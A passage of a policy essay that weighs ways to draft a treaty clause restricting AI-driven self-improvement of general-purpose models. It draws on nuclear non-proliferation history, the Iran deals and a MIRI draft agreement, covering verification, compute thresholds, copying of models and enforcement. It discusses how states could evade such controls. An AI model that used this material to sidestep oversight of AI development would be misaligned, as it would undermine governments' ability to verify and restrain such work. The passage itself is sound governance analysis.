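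| Agents also set the goals | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The readers mostly agree about the first and last rows, but a government in a hurry would probably choose one of the arrangements in between. These cases are harder than enrichment in one respect, because inspectors have no prohibited object to look for. The NPT prohibits nuclear explosive devices, and states argue about enrichment, an earlier step. In the invented clause, permitted and prohibited research are the same activity under different amounts of supervision.

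*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would presume that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. This avoids the difficulty of proving purpose, which weakened William Foster's 1968 test, but a state that believes it has a right to develop AI will not easily accept a rule that presumes its guilt.

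### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software that changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and that private companies lead its development. They add that governments share no sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz answers that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute. A stricter test is whether each difference changes how a government should write the red line.

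*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more confident and calls the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. The nuclear precedent is weakest on copying. Iran could dilute its 60% uranium in front of inspectors, but a government has no similar way to show that it has given up a trained model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the leading openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Barnett also works at MIRI, but the point about copying does not depend on its call for a halt. Because models are so easy to copy and run, an AI red line has to take effect before training finishes.

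The role of private companies matters less than it may seem, because governments already inspect private industry. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. A company could still hire someone in a second country to run agents on chips in a third. Scher and colleagues' draft would make each state responsible for the part that happens on its territory, and the words "permit anyone within its jurisdiction" are meant to do the same.

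The speed at which AI spreads is a bigger problem. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds AI similar to nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but warns that it spreads much faster and that traditional treaties may be too slow. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in the five years between two review conferences.

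*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between checking whether a state's declaration is correct and then checking whether it is complete. For the science project, a correct declaration would match what the agents did, and a complete one would mean that the government had no second project elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical inspection of data centres can often take their place. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to tell whether a manager who approved 100 changes understood any of them.

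Many proposals treat computing power as AI's equivalent of fissile material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the supply of computing power easier to control in one way, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59. Hatz reports objections to the comparison with fissile material, namely that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

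Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium because they are reusable machines that do a measurable amount of work. The likely weak point of controls on computing is that nothing fixes the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model. Physics does set the work needed to enrich uranium, so under the same enrichment assumptions, making a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium will take 193 separative work units in 2050, as it does today.

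The nuclear comparison is a better guide to the legal argument over an AI red line than to the line's technical limits. States disagree about Article IV because of its wording, their unequal positions and their distrust of one another, all of which could affect an AI treaty too.

### Listing what is permitted and forbidden

> AI systems may write code, run experiments and analyse results, but they may not change how a general-purpose model is trained unless a named person has approved the change.

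Under this version, the science project breaks the rule because its agents adopt changes without approval. The government could comply by having its staff approve about five changes every working day. The broad and narrow readers would probably agree on that outcome, but they could still argue about what counts as a general-purpose model.

The NPT supports this approach. It explicitly bans "other nuclear explosive devices", which settled Brazil's claim to a right to peaceful nuclear explosions. But it does not mention enrichment, which left a lasting dispute over whether states have a right to enrich.

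Scher and colleagues also list permitted work, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Such a list would deter few developing countries from joining, because it includes much of what they want from AI.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that AI companies are starting to pursue self-improvement, while researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes. The leading states, the United States and China, would have to restrict their own companies based on a list that might miss the dangerous steps and forbid harmless ones. Either could decline to join, and a red line on the most advanced AI would achieve little without them.

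Lists also go out of date. The MIRI draft would avoid this by allowing only approved techniques in medium-sized training runs, so that a new method is forbidden until someone approves it. But this effectively requires a licence for research, and a government that insisted on a right to research AI would have good reason to object.

### Setting a number that expires

> No Party shall permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations in which AI systems choose changes to the training method. This limit lapses after two years unless two thirds of the Parties renew it.

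Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they prevent disputes about what words mean. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The 2015 Iran deal is a closer precedent because inspectors could check its limits without interpreting Article IV.

The 10²⁴ figure comes from the MIRI draft, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. The table shows how quickly better training methods could weaken this limit during one two-year term. The assumed chip speed is again 40% of peak.

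| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Operations needed after two years to match a model that first took 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 200 days |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 12 hours |

The bottom row uses the highest published estimate, and the gains might not all carry over to such a small cluster. Limits on computing could also slow these gains, because researchers need computing power to develop and test better methods (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). But even the middle row shows that the parties could not renew the same number every two years. They would have to lower it each time, repeatedly asking states to give up something they had been allowed to do.

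A limit on training also leaves out the running of models, which is how the agents in the science project do their research. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing computing thresholds all count the operations used to train a model and attach no duties to running it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it, so a government could make many significant changes in separate small steps. The MIRI draft partly covers such changes with a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.

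A better number would measure self-improvement directly, since that is much closer to what the red line is meant to prevent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes one that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is above one when each improvement in AI's research ability adds enough to later research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. But a government would have to estimate how productive future research will be, and one that wanted to continue could always produce a result below one.

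This version is easier to join because it expires, so a government can commit for two years without settling its position permanently. Regular renewals also give weaker states bargaining power. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and when its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the leverage that later renewals would have given them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees two drawbacks to limits with a fixed end date. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare to race as soon as it does, and lobbyists can organise around the date. A further problem with the 2015 Iran deal was that the parties never agreed what Iran could do after the limits expired. Finke recommends that a new organisation use the initial period to specify the conditions under which development could safely continue.

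The drafters also have to decide what happens if the parties disagree about renewing the limit. In this version, just over a third of them can end it by refusing to renew. Snapback had the opposite default, under which the old sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. An AI limit that continued unless two thirds of the parties voted to end it would last longer, but states that claim a right to the technology would be much less willing to accept it.

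### Saying what suspends the right, and who decides

> A Party that denies inspectors access to a declared training site for 14 days may not rely on paragraph 2 until access resumes. A council of 15 Parties decides by a two-thirds majority whether this has happened, and the Party concerned does not vote.

This version assumes that another article requires inspections. It provides a body to declare the loss of the right and a known way to recover it, both of which Perkovich's argument about Iran lacked. The test is also easier to apply than one about intentions, because both sides can usually see whether inspectors got in.

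But a clear test can also produce a bad result. The strikes of June 2025 interrupted inspections in Iran, so under a 14-day rule a state could lose its right because it had been attacked. The drafters could add an exception for armed attack, but governments would then argue about when the danger had passed.

The council could also be as political as the IAEA Board, which treated South Korea's secret enrichment more leniently than Iran's undeclared work. The need for a two-thirds majority could also slow the council's decisions.

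Scher and colleagues set much shorter deadlines. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that fails, an Executive Council can rule that the state has violated the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so each could apparently block a finding against itself.

The draft also permits "protective actions", including military strikes, against a state that is developing superintelligence. A party may act on "credible evidence" as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The commentary lists the June 2025 strikes on Iran among its precedents. The drafters argue that explicit rules deter violations and make abuse easier to prevent, and they prohibit using such actions as a pretext for regime change or annexation. That may reassure an ally of Washington or Beijing, but a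 state with poor relations with both would be agreeing in advance not to treat an attack as aggression if the attack met the draft's conditions.

States that expect others to suspect them would therefore be the least likely to accept this version, and they may be the states whose membership matters most. A milder penalty, such as losing the right to buy chips until inspectors return, would keep more of them in the agreement.

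### Naming someone to interpret the clause

> Any Party may ask a panel of nine experts whether a planned activity is permitted. The panel answers within 60 days, and its answer binds all Parties.

Both the government behind the science project and a worried neighbouring state could ask this panel for an answer before training started. Giving neighbours access is important because only Iran and the IAEA could have used the arbitration clause in Iran's safeguards agreement, and neither did. An early answer also helps because governments cannot reliably delete the technology afterwards.

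Under the MIRI draft, a research division would answer questions from governments and researchers about which work is restricted. The head of the technical body could change urgent limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty for every party. This avoids the NPT's rigid amendment rules, but does so by removing the other states' power to refuse an amendment.

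The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Hatz cites a study that concludes the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed likely to make American dominance permanent. India or Brazil could object for the same reason to a council made up of only the two leading AI powers.

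An independent panel would answer that objection, but the United States and China would probably not let nine experts decide what their companies may build. An advisory panel would lose fewer members, but powerful states could ignore it, as they have largely ignored the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

### Guaranteeing access in return

> A Party that complies with paragraph 1 may buy or rent computing power for peaceful use at market prices. A supplier may refuse only if the panel has found that Party in breach.

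This replaces the vague promise of "fullest possible exchange" with something a state can use. It also shifts the burden to governments that dislike the science project, which would have to persuade the panel before they could withhold chips.

Belfield proposes a weaker exchange, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Access to those chips would be the main reason to join. But a rule against selling to outsiders does not oblige anyone to sell to members, so a state could pass every inspection and still find no company willing to supply it.

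The MIRI draft gives members more by presuming approval for chip sales between them, but it requires both the United States and China to consent to sales of the machines that make chips. This is much like offering states nuclear fuel without centrifuges. South Korea and Saudi Arabia could buy fuel and pressed for enrichment anyway, so some states would probably want their own chip factories too.

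There is little sign that the IAEA's fuel bank changed any state's plans. But a guaranteed supply of chips would be worth more to an ordinary buyer than guaranteed fuel, because advanced chips are scarce and the United States already restricts who may buy them.

It would also place a heavier burden on the supplier than the duty to contribute that Western governments resisted in 1967. The United States would have to give up most of its discretion over chip exports, including those to China, and would probably refuse. There is also a safety objection, because Barnett lists the spread of chips among the changes that would make later restraint difficult.

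Renting computing power is a possible compromise. The customer would not need to own a data centre, and the supplier could monitor the work and cut off a customer who broke the rules. A customer might still fear being left without supply, as Iran was with Eurodif, but contracts with suppliers in several countries would reduce that risk.

### The case for leaving the clause vague

Each redraft would make the rule clearer and give some state a new reason to stay out. The NPT is vague about enrichment, and about 190 states have joined it. A plain ban on enrichment would probably have kept out West Germany, which was about to join a centrifuge project. Suppliers would have found it hard to accept a plain guarantee of enrichment technology. The 2013 interim deal with Iran also depended on two sentences that each side could explain differently at home.

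Vagueness can also be a reasonable response to ignorance. Governments don't yet know which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and a precise rule that turned out to be wrong could be hard to correct. Hvylya's *Disciplined ambiguity replaces binding treaties in new nuclear arms control proposal* reports a related argument about nuclear arms from two Brookings scholars, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon. Now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has ended, they would replace binding ceilings with political benchmarks and exchanges of data. Uncertainty would remain, but within limits that governments could interpret. For AI, states could report their largest automated research projects before they agree which ones to forbid.

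The objection to deliberate ambiguity is that the dispute returns when someone has a strong interest in one answer. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine security commitments in exchange for its joining the NPT without nuclear weapons. *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28* (Soldatenko, 2023) treats the memorandum as a case of such ambiguity. The question of what the commitments required of the other signatories became urgent only when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and by then Ukraine had no nuclear weapons left to bargain with.

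New technology can expose an old ambiguity too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defences in space, announced that the treaty's unchanged text allowed more testing of new technologies than earlier administrations had said.

Some vagueness about the grounds for withdrawal is probably unavoidable, but governments can accept it if the notice period and the consequences of leaving are clear. Arms control treaties commonly let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* cites the view that each state judges this for itself but must do so in good faith. The MIRI draft uses the same formula but also requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip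 clusters. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began to build a rival data centre.

Iran's case suggests that paragraph 2 of the invented agreement can stay ambiguous, because inspectors do not need to know whether a state is exercising a right or using a permission. Paragraph 1 needs precise terms, because inspectors cannot check "human direction" until someone defines it. The 2015 deal similarly left the question of a right open while setting precise limits. Its main limits held for as long as the United States stayed in, though its collapse left neither side with a settled legal position.

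Leaving paragraph 1 vague would also gain the parties much less time than it did under the NPT. The NPT had been in force for 33 years when the IAEA confirmed Iran's undeclared nuclear work. Companies are already starting to pursue self-improving AI, so the first hard case could arise before the parties' first review conference.

Wide membership may matter less at the start of an AI agreement than it did for the NPT. Many industrial countries could have built a bomb in the 1960s, whereas only a few can train the most advanced AI today. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States and China could therefore begin with a precise rule for themselves, but they would have only that couple of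 years to offer other states terms worth accepting.
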